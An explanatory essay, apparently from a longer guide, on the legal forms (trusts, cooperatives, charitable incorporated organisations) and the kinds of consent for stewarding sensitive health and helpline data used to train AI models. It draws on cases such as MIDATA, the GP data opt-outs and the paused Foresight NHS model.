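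This answer seems right, but it gives trustees less protection than ownership would. Property rights hold against everyone, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the helpline's developer passes the transcripts or the trained weights to a second company, the trustees have no contract with that company. They may have a claim if the second company knew that the material was confidential, but they would first need to find out about the transfer.

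A trust can also be legally valid without serving the people whose data it holds. Lau and colleagues imagine a phone company with data on its customers' movements and a transport company with data on its trains. The two firms give a trustee access to both datasets, and the trustee lets developers build apps from them and follows the firms' instructions. This is a valid data trust, but its beneficiaries are the two companies, and the phone users whose movements are recorded have no say. Anyone judging a data trust should therefore check who its founding deed names as beneficiaries.

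### Which GDPR rights a trustee can use

A contract requires the record-holder's agreement. If a hospital or company refuses to negotiate, trustees would need to rely on the legal rights of the people in the records, chiefly those under the GDPR.

It matters here whether a trustee owns a right or only uses it on somebody's behalf. McFarlane thinks that data protection rights could be trust property if people can transfer them, which he calls "a big 'if'". The European Commission stated in its 2020 draft of the Data Governance Act that people could not confer or delegate these rights to a data cooperative. Legislators dropped that wording from the final Act of 2022, but described the rights as personal and said that people cannot waive them. An outright transfer therefore looks very doubtful in the EU, and hardly less doubtful in the UK, where the rights come from the same original text.

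Using a right on someone's behalf is much easier. In the UK a solicitor or relative can already ask for a person's records with that person's authority, and a trustee could do the same for thousands of people. What the trustee could achieve depends on the right:

- Access: a person can ask almost any organisation for a copy of the data it holds on them, so this is the most useful right for a trustee. The organisation may hold back parts that would expose someone else, which in social work files can be a large share.
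- Portability: a person can have data moved to another organisation, but only data they provided themselves, and only if the organisation relies on their consent or on a contract with them. Most NHS care rests on neither, so trustees could not build a collection of hospital records this way.
- Erasure: a person can demand deletion in some circumstances, but an organisation can often refuse if it needs the records for legal duties, public health or research.

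A suitable non-profit can also take complaints to the regulator or to court for people who authorise it. Consent is harder to delegate because the GDPR requires it to be specific and informed, and a general instruction to a trustee to agree to whatever seems sensible meets neither requirement.

McFarlane has suggested a way round the ban on transfers, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes. The patient keeps her right but declares that she holds it on trust for the data trustee, who gets the benefit of it and must use that benefit as the terms of the data trust require. No right changes hands. The arrangement is ingenious, but it makes the patient a trustee as well, with duties to the very organisation that is supposed to look after her. And if she cannot waive her rights, a court would be unlikely to stop her from using them as she pleased. I would not expect a small charity to

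 want to be the first to test it in court.

In practice, a trustee of GDPR rights is an agent for many people, each of whom can cancel their permission. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so the trustee has no such permission for an archive's older files. A caller to an anonymous helpline who wants her transcript would first have to prove which one is hers, giving up the anonymity that made her willing to call.

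### Brixham, Born in Scotland and the missing trustees

The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme meant to put data trusts into practice, backed pilots in 2021. The Brixham project set out to let residents of a fishing town in Devon decide together how others use data about their community. Born in Scotland aimed to give families a say over data on pregnancy and early childhood, which researchers want for studying children's health. A third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, concerned family doctors' records.

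The law on data trusts was unsettled when these projects began. In June 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) was still paying researchers to find out whether the GDPR allows people to mandate a trust to exercise their rights. Born in Scotland also came under a different law of property, and the 2025 Act does not extend to Scotland. In 2024 Field Reid and Modhvadia found no mature model of data stewardship, which suggests that neither Brixham nor Born in Scotland had become one.

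Reviews for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, found that real projects fall short of being data trusts mainly in the role of their trustees. Finding trustees is harder than pooling data or convening an advisory panel, because a trustee has to be independent of the record-holder and the developers, understand both law and machine learning, and accept personal liability for mistakes. Few people qualify, and fewer would do it unpaid. It is much easier to call a project a data trust, and projects as different as the Serpentine's Choral Data Trust and a London borough's parking data project have used the name.

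Even the Ada Lovelace Institute's worked example has a trustee with divided loyalties. In it, a school's pupils and parents pool their rights over data collected by an online learning platform, and a trustee bargains with the platform's owner. Pupils want to know how long their data will be kept, while the school wants to keep it for years to track progress. The trustee sits on the board that oversees a group of participating schools, and would sooner or later have to choose between the pupils and the schools.

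Bart van der Sloot and Esther Keymolen raise more basic doubts in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?* (2022). Supporters say these models benefit everyone because an independent person protects citizens' interests, citizens become more willing to share, and more projects get their data. Van der Sloot and Keymolen see clear dangers in taking decisions away from the citizen, and note that the person who decides may also consider the general interest. A trustee who weighs a caller's privacy against the benefits of medical research is no longer acting for the caller alone. Another risk is that funders might judge a trust by how much data it releases, which would make a trustee who often refuses look like a failure.

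Giving each citizen control of her own data, the alternative these critics contrast with trusts, has the weaknesses that Viljoen identified. Their criticism is a better argument for limiting trustees than for doing without them. A trust deed can forbid certain uses, require a vote before any AI training, and let people withdraw their own records. It should also specify whether trustees may consider the public interest, so that the question is not left to a court.

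### Where trust law is absent

Many countries, including Germany, have no general equivalent of the English trust, but their lawyers can create some of the same duties by other means. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to the Sparkassen, German savings banks whose structure includes a fiduciary responsibility to their customers. Quebec's civil code has its own form of trust, in which property belongs to a purpose. It can hold only rights with an economic value, which may exclude the right to see one's medical file.

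Californians can by law appoint an authorised agent to make requests about their data, and South Korea has a similar rule. Such an agent can do much of what an English trustee of GDPR rights could do, without any argument about whether those rights count as property. Courts' long experience of supervising trustees is harder to replace. A contract can copy a trustee's duties, but the people in the records may have to persuade a judge to enforce them in unfamiliar ways.

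### When a legal trust is worth attempting

A true legal trust makes sense when the trustees would have something definite to hold. The case is strongest when a record-holder will sign a contract giving the trustees a veto over AI training, or will hand them the only copy of the records. If the trustees would only have permission to make GDPR requests on people's behalf, a simple agency agreement serves the same purpose at lower cost.

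The beneficiaries also need to be able to use the courts. A patients' association with 300 members, a lawyer on call and money set aside for a dispute can enforce a trust much more easily than everyone who ever rang a helpline, most of whom will never know that their trust exists. A charitable trust with an active regulator would suit the helpline better, although the callers could not sue. Where people distrust or cannot afford the courts, as Research ICT Africa found in much of South Africa, the deed also needs to include a free complaints process.

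The trustees must be people whom neither the record-holder nor a developer can appoint or remove. A project that cannot find and pay such trustees should not call itself a trust, because the name will lead others to expect a loyalty that nobody owes them.

The trustees have to be in place before anyone trains a model, while they can still refuse access. At that stage they should also make the developer promise to keep the model's weights where the trustees can check them, and to share them only with parties that have signed the same terms.

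## Using a cooperative or a charity instead

A group that cannot find trustees, or has nothing definite for them to hold, can set up a cooperative or a charity. Both are ordinary legal forms, with registrars, model rules and lawyers who know them. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute described data cooperatives as an existing model and data trusts as a possible one that still needed pilots.

To judge how an organisation will treat the people in its records, it is more useful to ask to whom its managers owe their duties, who can remove them, and what they may do with a surplus than whether it is called a cooperative or a charity. Even a small organisation may have a surplus, because a developer who badly wants a rare set of records may offer far more than it costs to look after them.

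The table applies to England and Wales. In it, the charity is a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) with voting members, and the company has shareholders.

| Form | To whom do the managers owe their duties? | Who can remove them? | What may happen to a surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The beneficiaries named in the deed | A court, or anyone to whom the deed gives that power | It goes to the beneficiaries on the deed's terms |
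| Cooperative | The cooperative, which exists for its members | The members, by vote | Members can share it or reinvest it, within the rules |
| Charity (CIO) | The charity and the section of the public it exists to help | The voting members or, in serious cases, the Charity Commission | The charity must spend it on its purposes |
| Ordinary company | The company, which normally means its commercial success | The shareholders, by vote | Shareholders can take it as dividends |

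A trust can require its trustees to be loyal only to the people in the records. But a trust is not a legal person, so the trustees have to sign its contracts themselves. *Fostering trustworthy data sharing* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour, 2021) rejected English trusts for this reason. A cooperative, a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) or a company signs in its own name and remains a party to the contract when its managers change. This is useful with AI because a developer may still be running a model long after the people who negotiated the data licence have retired.

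These legal forms determine who can agree to training and who can dismiss the people who make a bad agreement. They don't bind the developer, so the steward has to rely on its contract with the developer.

### How a data cooperative works

Members of a cooperative usually have one vote each, however much they have put in, and elect a board to run it between meetings. A dairy cooperative sells its members' milk and divides the surplus according to how much each farmer supplied. A data cooperative can do the same with records, but it has no easy way to measure how much each record contributed to a model. Equal shares are simpler, and probably fairer to someone whose record is short because she could rarely get a doctor's appointment.

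English law also has the community benefit society. Its members vote, as in a cooperative, but it serves the wider community and does not pay its surplus to members. It suits a group that wants to vote on how its records are used without payments influencing the result.

Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) is the fullest comparison of such projects. It draws on three case studies and a survey of 45 people who ran or studied them. Half of those who answered for a project reported 1,000 members or fewer, and four in five of the projects were less than five years old or not yet running. Only a quarter earned any income, by charging members or by selling analysis or access to data. The rest relied mainly on grants, public money or private investment.

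### MIDATA, Driver's Seat and Open Humans

ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data that started in 2015. People keep medical records and genetic data in an account and can offer them to particular studies. In 2021, a proposal from a hospital or drug company needed approval from an ethics board and a simple majority vote of the general assembly. Each person then decided whether to take part, and could withdraw consent later. Joining cost a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs, and most of the cooperative's funding seems to have come from grants and other private money.

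MIDATA's procedure comes close to giving both the group and the individual a veto. Its weakness is that the assembly consists only of members, and people could have an account without joining the cooperative. Someone without membership could therefore keep her records in MIDATA and refuse to take part in a study, but have no vote on whether MIDATA approved it.

Driver's Seat, founded in Colorado in 2019, was a for-profit cooperative of drivers and couriers who worked for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. Members uploaded data about their work, and the cooperative's app showed them how to earn more. The cooperative also sold combined figures on traffic and journeys to public authorities, and these sales were its only source of revenue in 2021. Workers held at least 51% of the seats on the board and were entitled to at least 51% of the profits, as Colorado law required. Members gave consent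 once, when they signed up. The board then decided on every sale, and a member who disagreed could only withdraw and ask by email for her data to be deleted.

Open Humans is an American non-profit started in 2015, not a cooperative. It had 12,364 members in September 2021 and relied on foundation grants. Members decided individually, project by project, whether to share their data, and no vote could bind them. Any member could propose a study or help review one, and the community could remove a project from the site. One project at the time was about neovaginas, which the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute gave as an example of a subject that conventional research often neglects.

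None of the three case studies mentions a licence to train an AI model, but if one of the organisations did grant one, its way of sharing data would matter a great deal. Open Humans gave approved researchers a copy of the data, and MIDATA gave them access to individual records. A researcher with permission for a "study" could have trained a model on either, unless the terms ruled it out. Driver's Seat released only totals and averages. This kept its members' records under its control, but totals are far less useful for training than individual histories. A steward that wants developers to use the histories would need to ask its members explicitly about training, and would do better to have developers train on its own systems than to send them a copy.

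These details date from 2021, and small organisations that depend on grants often change what they do or close. Anyone who wants to copy one of the three should first check whether it still operates and who now pays its staff.

### The opt-outs of 2021

The best-documented English proposal for a charity began with patients refusing to share their records. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's data systems in England, announced a new programme to collect family doctors' records for research and planning. The programme would replace names with codes and treat patients as having agreed unless they opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month. NHS Digital paused the programme and promised to redesign it completely.

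Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, see the refusals of a million patients as an exception to the rule that people described in records cannot bargain, because so many refusals at once threatened the value of the whole collection. The patients had this power because NHS Digital announced its plan before it collected the data.

The General Practice Data Trust study, which the Data Trusts Initiative funded in 2022, examined why people had opted out and whether a data trust might change their minds. Researchers at the University of Manchester surveyed 184 patients and 86 family doctors. They interviewed 18 people: ten patients, two doctors or practice managers, and six others, including campaigners and medical researchers. They held two online focus groups with 22 people in all, about half of whom had opted out or said they would have.

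Most participants were willing to share their records for research that helped the NHS. They distrusted private companies, and nobody in the focus groups spoke well of the profit motive. One person compared the 2021 programme to "a thief coming into the house". Participants wanted to know who would use the data and what the NHS would get in return, and some wanted patients to make up most of the board. They generally liked the idea of a data trust, though one feared "a compliant board of trustees".

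The study does not show what the million people thought. Nobody had kept a central list of them, so the researchers recruited participants through social media, the local press, their own contacts and a newsletter from the Patients Association, a charity. At least ten of the 22 people in the focus groups worked or volunteered in health and care, or belonged to an organisation in that field. Few doctors had time for an interview. The researchers acknowledge that some views may have been stronger or more common in the groups than among patients generally. They also did not set up a working trust, which was never their aim, so we do not know whether one would have changed the mind of anyone who opted out.

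### The case for a charitable incorporated organisation

Redhead and colleagues then looked for a legal form that would meet the participants' demands. They first considered an ordinary company but rejected it because its directors owe their loyalty to the company, even if it has social aims and no shareholders. A patient who thinks the directors have betrayed her therefore can't sue them for breaching a duty of loyalty to her.

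A charity must have exclusively charitable purposes. In England and Wales, each purpose must fall within a list of 13 in the Charities Act 2011 and be for the public benefit. The list includes the advancement of health, and the Charity Commission's guidance gives medical research charities as an example. Redhead and colleagues suggest a purpose such as supporting the use of family doctors' records for medical research "on terms acceptable to patients". The quoted condition is valuable because it gives trustees a reason to refuse a useful study that patients would hate.

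No statute defines public benefit, and the courts have avoided giving a complete definition. A data charity would probably meet the public benefit test by giving approved researchers access to its records and requiring them to publish their findings. It could charge for access, and charge companies more than universities, as long as the public also benefited. It would have to put the income back into its work.

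Charities can take several legal forms. A charitable trust or association is not a legal person. A charitable company, such as UK Biobank, which holds a large store of volunteers' health data, is a legal person but must comply with both company and charity law. The charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), available since 2013, is a legal person with only one regulator, the Charity Commission. Its members have limited liability, and trustees who act honestly and reasonably are unlikely to have to pay for mistakes themselves. This should make trustees easier to find than for a trust.

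Redhead and colleagues prefer the version of the charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) that has a wider voting membership. Members can elect trustees, remove them after a fair process, change the constitution and close the charity. The trustees can delegate decisions about data access to a committee of patients or experts, which must include at least one trustee. The charity could exclude drug companies from membership, or admit them as a separate class that pays a fee and has limited votes. People who want a say without legal duties could become associate members, who have no vote but can sit on committees.

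The proposal's weak point is supervision. Redhead and colleagues doubt that the Charity Commission has the resources to oversee a body holding records from all over England, so they suggest exempting the body from registration and giving it a specialist regulator. NHS England would be an obvious candidate, but it has absorbed NHS Digital, the organisation whose plans caused the opt-outs. A helpline or a single clinic would not have this problem, so the CIO may suit small stewards better than the national one the researchers proposed it for.

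Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues thought a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders, was a strong candidate. They wanted to add an independent guardian, as in Jersey and Guernsey foundations, to oversee the governing council. Such a guardian can have the power to veto the council's decisions. English law has no such office, but a company could try to create one in its rules. For marginalised people, the guardian could be an organisation they already trust.

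A guardian with a veto over AI training might protect callers or patients better than a vague charitable purpose. But company members can usually remove the guardian by changing the rules with a three-quarters majority, whereas a CIO needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes. A CIO could also give an outside body a say, though its lawyers would have to ensure the trustees could still do their duty.

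### Who takes part and who benefits

Participants in the Manchester study wanted the whole NHS to benefit, and a charity suits that aim well. In a national collection of family doctors' records, the people in the records are nearly the same people as the public. When the records cover only a small group, a charity can serve the public in ways that harm that group.

Trustees of a charity for the advancement of education could have approved the research on the Havasupai tribe's blood in good faith, because studies of ancient migration add to knowledge. The people it hurt would have been a few hundred among the millions whom the charity served. Voting members are constrained too. Each member of a CIO has a legal duty to vote in the way she honestly thinks will best further the charity's purposes, which may not be the way that best protects her or her family. Charitable status does not rule out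 commercial deals either. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, founded a company and gave it data from the helpline's conversations.

A cooperative has the opposite bias, because its members can vote for their own interests and nobody can tell them to put the public first. But this helps only people who join and take part. Members have to read proposals, understand what a model might reveal, and attend meetings, perhaps after a night shift or with children at home. Even the Manchester focus groups, where participants only had to join an online conversation, included many people with a background in health. A cooperative of homeless people or asylum seekers could easily end up controlled by the few members with time, good English and a stable address.

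Money can distort a cooperative's votes too. A £50 payment matters far more to someone who cannot pay the electricity bill than to someone who can, so the poorest members have the strongest reason to accept a bad licence. People in the records who never joined would get nothing, though the model would have been trained on their data as well. A cooperative can reduce these problems by charging no fee and paying members for their time, whichever way they vote.

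Charities find it harder to pay the people who run them, because their trustees are generally volunteers. A charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) can give decisions on AI training to a committee and pay the committee members who are not trustees. The people with the most at stake then get paid for their work, and the trustees remain responsible for the charity as a whole.

### Where the EU rules stand

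The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, which does not apply in Britain, sets rules for two kinds of organisation that pass on other people's data.

A data intermediation service connects people or firms that have data with others who want it, and a data cooperative that negotiates for its members can count as one. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, an intermediary may charge for its services but may not use the data for its own purposes. At present it must also sell any other services through a separate legal entity. A cooperative that wanted to train and sell its own model would therefore probably need a second organisation to do it.

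A data altruism organisation collects data that people give for the general interest, without payment beyond their costs. To register, it must be a non-profit, be open about its funding and activities, and get explicit, specific consent that people can withdraw. Registration is voluntary and lets the organisation use an EU label, but few organisations have registered. In March 2025 the European Commission listed one, a Barcelona association that works with urban data. Ireland registered the EU's fourth in February 2026, an organisation that collects data on electricity tariffs and usage, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CCPC registers first ‘data-altruism’ body* (2026). MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* reports that the Commission has given up writing a detailed rulebook for these organisations because of the low uptake.

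These rules still apply, despite recent amendments to EU digital law. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the amendments in force since July 2026 changed deadlines in the AI Act, while those on data are not yet law. National governments agreed their position on the data amendments on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the governments' position, would repeal the Data Governance Act and put a lighter version of its rules into another law. The compulsory regime for data intermediaries would become voluntary, and intermediaries could offer other services from the same legal entity as long as they kept the functions apart. The draft would also drop the planned European consent form for data altruism, the rulebook, and each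 country's duty to have a policy on the subject.

According to the draft, the compulsory rules cost too much in a young market and make it hard for intermediaries to support themselves. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that compulsory registration was meant to give the trust label some legal force. Intermediaries may well need rules that cost less to follow, but the change to the separation rules could let one firm negotiate for patients while selling AI services to the hospitals it negotiates with. Marginalised people would find that conflict of interest hard to detect.

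The same package could also weaken cooperatives. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want to let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, though people could still object. A cooperative whose bargaining power comes from its members' consent would have less to offer a company that already holds their data.

The final text may differ, and a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees contains its own new rules on intermediaries. A steward that starts work in the EU today has to follow the 2022 Act. It should also write the independence it wants into its constitution, so that a change in EU law will not remove it.

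### An example of choosing a form

Imagine an English association for people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in Britain mostly affects people of African and Caribbean descent. It has 900 members, about 60 of whom come to meetings. Three hospitals have agreed to let a steward decide whether AI can be trained on the records of their 2,500 sickle cell patients. A company offers £250,000 to use the records to train a model that predicts severe attacks of pain. Patients might get treatment sooner, but a doctor could use a low predicted risk as a reason to doubt someone who asks for pain relief.

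An ordinary company is the wrong steward because its directors would have a strong incentive to take the money. A trust could hold the hospitals' promises, but the association cannot find anyone willing to sign a long licence as a trustee.

A cooperative could share the fee among its 900 members, at about £278 each. But at least 1,600 of the patients are not members, and many of them may never have heard of the association, so members would be voting to sell other people's records and keeping the proceeds. Signing up nearly all the patients would mostly remove this objection, but the association should not count on doing that when it gets 60 people to a meeting.

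A CIO fits better if its purpose is narrow. "To advance the health of people with sickle cell disease" is safer than "to advance health", because it does not allow the trustees to sacrifice these patients' interests for the benefit of everyone else. Membership would be free and open to every patient and to the parents of children with the disease, but not to developers. Members would elect the trustees, most of whom would have to be patients or relatives.

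Under the constitution, proposals for AI training would go to a paid committee of ten patients, some chosen by lottery, and one trustee. The committee could refuse a proposal on its own, but approval would also need a vote of the members, and each patient could still keep her record out. The £250,000 would fund specialist nurses at the three hospitals rather than payments to individuals. The CIO itself would sign the licence, so a board elected ten years later could still sue if the company broke the terms.

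If the association is already a charity, it could take on the job itself by adding the committee to its constitution. That would save money, but its trustees also have to raise funds, and the company might be a generous donor. A separate charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) would keep the people who need the company's money out of the decision about the records.

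## Getting consent to train a model

The sickle cell charity in the last example has a committee, a members' vote and a company waiting to start, but it still has to work out whether to ask each of the 2,500 patients for consent. Lawyers and researchers use "consent" to mean three things: a legal ground for using personal data, permission to pass on what a patient told a doctor in confidence, and a person's agreement to take part in research. A steward may need all of them or none, and getting one does not mean it has the others.

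### Data protection, confidentiality and research ethics

A data controller must have a legal ground for using personal data, but consent is only one of several, so a steward seldom needs it to train a model. Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, and can withdraw it as easily as she gave it. A hospital can hardly prove that a patient felt free to refuse while it was treating her. NHS bodies and universities therefore usually rely on their public task, and charities and companies on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people in the records. Health data need a further condition, which in the UK is usually that the work is research in the public interest, with safeguards.

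A hospital that meets data protection rules must still meet its separate duty of medical confidentiality. A doctor can share a patient's notes with a nurse who is treating that patient, but training a model is not treatment, so the hospital needs the patient's consent, a law that obliges it to hand over the notes, or official permission to go without consent. In England and Wales, the Health Research Authority can give that permission for medical research, after advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group, if asking patients is impracticable. A counselling charity may owe its callers a similar duty, but it may not be able to use this route, which is for patient information.

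*OpenSAFELY data extraction*, guidance for English family doctors on a platform for analysing patient records, gives separate legal grounds for data protection and confidentiality. For data protection it cites statutory and government purposes, and for confidentiality it cites the law that requires practices to share the data.

Research ethics committees normally expect informed consent but can waive it, and do so for generative models. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a model that forecasts what will happen to intensive-care patients, and the American hospital group's ethics board waived consent. Sometimes researchers need no waiver. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) pre-trained a model on data from a source covering about 75 million patients and treated the work as exempt because an expert had certified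 the data as de-identified under US privacy rules. The expert last renewed that certificate in December 2020, before AI agents could search the web to identify the person a record describes.

*Poisson Super Learning For Survival And Competing Risks* (2026), a Danish study, had approval from a regional data protection office to use personal data and from the Danish Patient Safety Authority to see patient records. Danish law required neither ethics approval nor consent because the study used only existing registers.

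Under data protection law, the sickle cell charity and its hospitals could probably rely on legitimate interests or a public task, plus the research condition. They would still need ethics approval, and either the patients' consent or official permission to set confidentiality aside. The charity can reach many of these patients through their clinics, so it should ask for their consent even if a lawyer finds a way to proceed without it. It should also explain that consent is not its data protection ground, because patients who think everything rests on their consent will expect withdrawal to undo everything.

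### Specific, broad, dynamic and opt-out consent

| Kind | What the person does | What it costs the steward | Main weakness for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Agrees to one named project | A new request for every project, and staff to chase replies | People who have moved or don't answer letters drop out, so the model learns less about them |
| Broad | Agrees once to an area of research | One request, then a committee to judge projects for years | People who signed a decade ago could not have pictured a generative model |
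| Dynamic | Chooses project by project through an online account | Software, support and up-to-date contact details | It excludes people without a private phone or email, and others stop reading the requests |
| Opt-out | Does nothing unless she objects | Publicity and a register of objections | Silence may mean that she never heard about it |

MIDATA's process, a vote followed by a personal choice, is a form of dynamic consent. It works best for people who chose to open an account. Broad consent costs little but depends on whoever later decides how the data is used. The Havasupai donors signed a broad form, and the people who made those decisions were not answerable to them.

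An opt-out is not consent under data protection law, because silence does not count as agreement. A steward who offers one therefore needs another legal ground for using the records. An opt-out can also exclude more than the patient intends. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rise of roughly 60,000 NHS data opt-outs in four months. A patient who opts out because she objects to Palantir, an American company that supplies an NHS data platform, may also drop out of studies she would have supported.

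An opt-out works better when patients help to oversee the research. Researchers trained an earlier version of Foresight on records from two hospital trusts, one of them a mental health trust. According to *Foresight* (2022), the mental health records were covered by ethics approval, a right to opt out and oversight involving people who used the service.

### People who cannot freely agree or refuse

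Someone who contacts a helpline in a crisis will accept almost any terms to get a reply. Crisis Text Line relied on a link to its terms at the start of a conversation to get consent. A helpline should instead ask for consent days later, and only if the caller has said that a follow-up message is safe, because a violent partner may read it. Few callers will answer, and the helpline should treat the rest as not having agreed.

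Parents usually consent for children. The Covid infection survey behind *Symptom clusters in Long COVID in the UK* (2026) required written consent from parents or carers for children aged 2 to 15, and children aged 10 or over also had to agree in writing. That rule is sensible for a survey, but a model may still be running when the child is thirty. A steward should therefore wait until the young person can decide, or at least ask again at 16 before the next round of training. Parental consent makes no sense for a children's helpline, because the call may be about the parent.

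Scotland's Health and Wellbeing Census asked more than 130,000 pupils about subjects including bullying and, for some, sexual experiences. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which draws on BBC reports, the survey form told pupils that the information would not be shared. A different website mentioned possible use for research, and a charity created by the Scottish government later advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers deleted the data. Deletion would have achieved much less if someone had already trained a model on the answers.

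In England, when dementia or severe illness leaves an adult unable to decide for themselves, a "consultee", often a relative, can advise on what the person would have wanted. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* accepts a consultee's advice for approved studies. A consultee who knows that her father liked helping medical researchers may not know whether he would have wanted his records used to train a commercial model.

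A doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after a patient dies, and no relative inherits a general power to consent. A steward should follow any refusal the patient made in life. It should also check who else appears in the file, since a dead woman's case notes may describe her living children.

Dependence on a service is harder to notice. A hostel resident may sign a consent form because the person holding it also allocates the rooms. Someone from outside the hostel should ask for consent instead, and hostel staff should never learn who refused. This costs money and will probably lead to more refusals.

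### What a consent form should now cover

A form that asks people to let "approved researchers use your data" leaves out most of what matters about training. The steward should explain that the model will keep working after the study ends and may, in rare cases, reproduce something from a record. The form should also deal with four other things:

- Fine-tuning: may other people train the finished model further, and who has to approve it?
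- Release: will the weights stay on the steward's computers, or will outsiders get a copy that nobody can recall?
- Commercial use: which company gains, what does it pay, and who receives the money?
- Withdrawal: what can the steward still do if someone changes her mind after training?

For a clinic, the wording could be quite short:

> We want to use your record to train a computer model that predicts severe pain. The model will stay on our computers, and no one may train it for another purpose unless our patient committee agrees. A company will pay us £250,000, which we will spend on nurses. You can leave at any time, and we will not use your record in later training. We cannot take out what the model has already learned from it. Your care will be the same whatever you decide.

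This form can be short because the terms behind it are strict. A steward that plans to publish the model's weights has to explain that anyone could then adapt the model for any purpose without the steward knowing. It should ask for consent to publication separately, so that a patient can agree to training but refuse publication. The steward would then need a second model, trained without her record, to publish, or would have to leave her record out altogether. If that is too expensive, it should not offer the choice.

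Individual forms also don't replace the permission of a group, where one has the authority to decide.

### The Foresight case

Nobody asked patients for consent before researchers trained Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England. In 2020 the government had directed the NHS to collect coded records from family doctors for COVID-19 purposes. Practices had to supply them, so neither data protection law nor the duty of confidentiality required patients' consent. The main protection for patients was that the records could be used only for COVID-19 purposes.

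Opt-outs protected some patients but not others. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, explains that patients who had registered an objection with their own practice stayed out of the collection. The separate national opt-out did not apply because of a pandemic exception, so the data probably included some people who had told the NHS not to use their records for research.

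The researchers got access through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). In 2020 the NHS had approved a large project on heart disease and COVID-19, and the centre's own board then approved smaller projects within it, including Foresight, which began in 2023. HDR UK's public register lists Foresight as *CCU078*, a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". Members of the public helped to review the project. NHS England had said that a group including doctors' representatives would review any application for family doctors' data, but medConfidential found no sign of Foresight in that group's published minutes.

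The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the model stayed there too. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, dating from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but could not see the records or the model.

The data had no names, but each person's events remained linked. medConfidential points out that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knew those dates and had access to the data could find the rest of her history.

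The project's backers announced it on 7 May 2025. medConfidential later complained that the publicity had barely mentioned COVID-19. The announcement from the NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre, a project partner, did say that the model was restricted to COVID-related research, but it gave more space to predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses, and to the researchers' hope of widening the scope.

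The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs were the two doctors' bodies whose concerns led to the June pause. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also ended the centre's power to approve projects, according to medConfidential's account of the minutes. NHS England's independent advisers then examined projects that the centre had approved but that had not yet started, and did not support most of them.

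NHS England does not appear to have published the outcome of the review. In its case study, last edited on 14 July 2025, it describes the project as "currently paused", and medConfidential reported in 2026 that it was still paused. In September 2025 the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) recorded that the regulator had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. The ICO's conclusions are known only through medConfidential, which is not a neutral source. By its account, the ICO decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules.

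In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. When their access stopped, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun testing predictions, but had not yet asked to take any results out. medConfidential adds that the project has still not gone to NHS England's advisers for approval.

medConfidential's evidence about the missing review is strong, and its accusations of deliberate deception go further than that evidence. A model of illness across the pandemic might fit the legal purpose. But a patient who knew only that the NHS was collecting her records to deal with COVID-19 would not have expected a general model of her medical future, and her doctor did not expect it either. The pause was effective because the weights had never left. If the researchers had published them in May, NHS England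 would have had nothing useful to pause in June.

The rules on the data have since changed. According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, the Health Secretary told it in February 2026 to share the pandemic collection for wider research, a new purpose for data it already collects. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) limit the sharing to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent, or for whom someone else has properly agreed. This would not have covered Foresight, because the 57 million people in its data had not joined a study. Long-running studies such as UK Biobank, whose volunteers agreed to health research when they signed up between 2006 and 2010, also face the difficult decision of whether that agreement includes training a generative model.

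### The DARE UK dialogue

For *A pilot public dialogue* (2026), DARE UK, a programme that works on secure environments for research data, held three in-person workshops in autumn 2025 with 22 members of the public in Balsall Heath, Birmingham. It particularly wanted people who knew little about the subject. Participants heard presentations, talked in small groups and did interactive exercises before giving their views.

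Participants were optimistic that AI trained on sensitive data could benefit the public. They wanted strict privacy, clearer consent and training data that represented everyone, and they worried about commercial involvement. They also wanted existing safeguards to remain adequate for AI. These safeguards include the Five Safes, a framework for checking the people, projects, settings, data and outputs involved in research.

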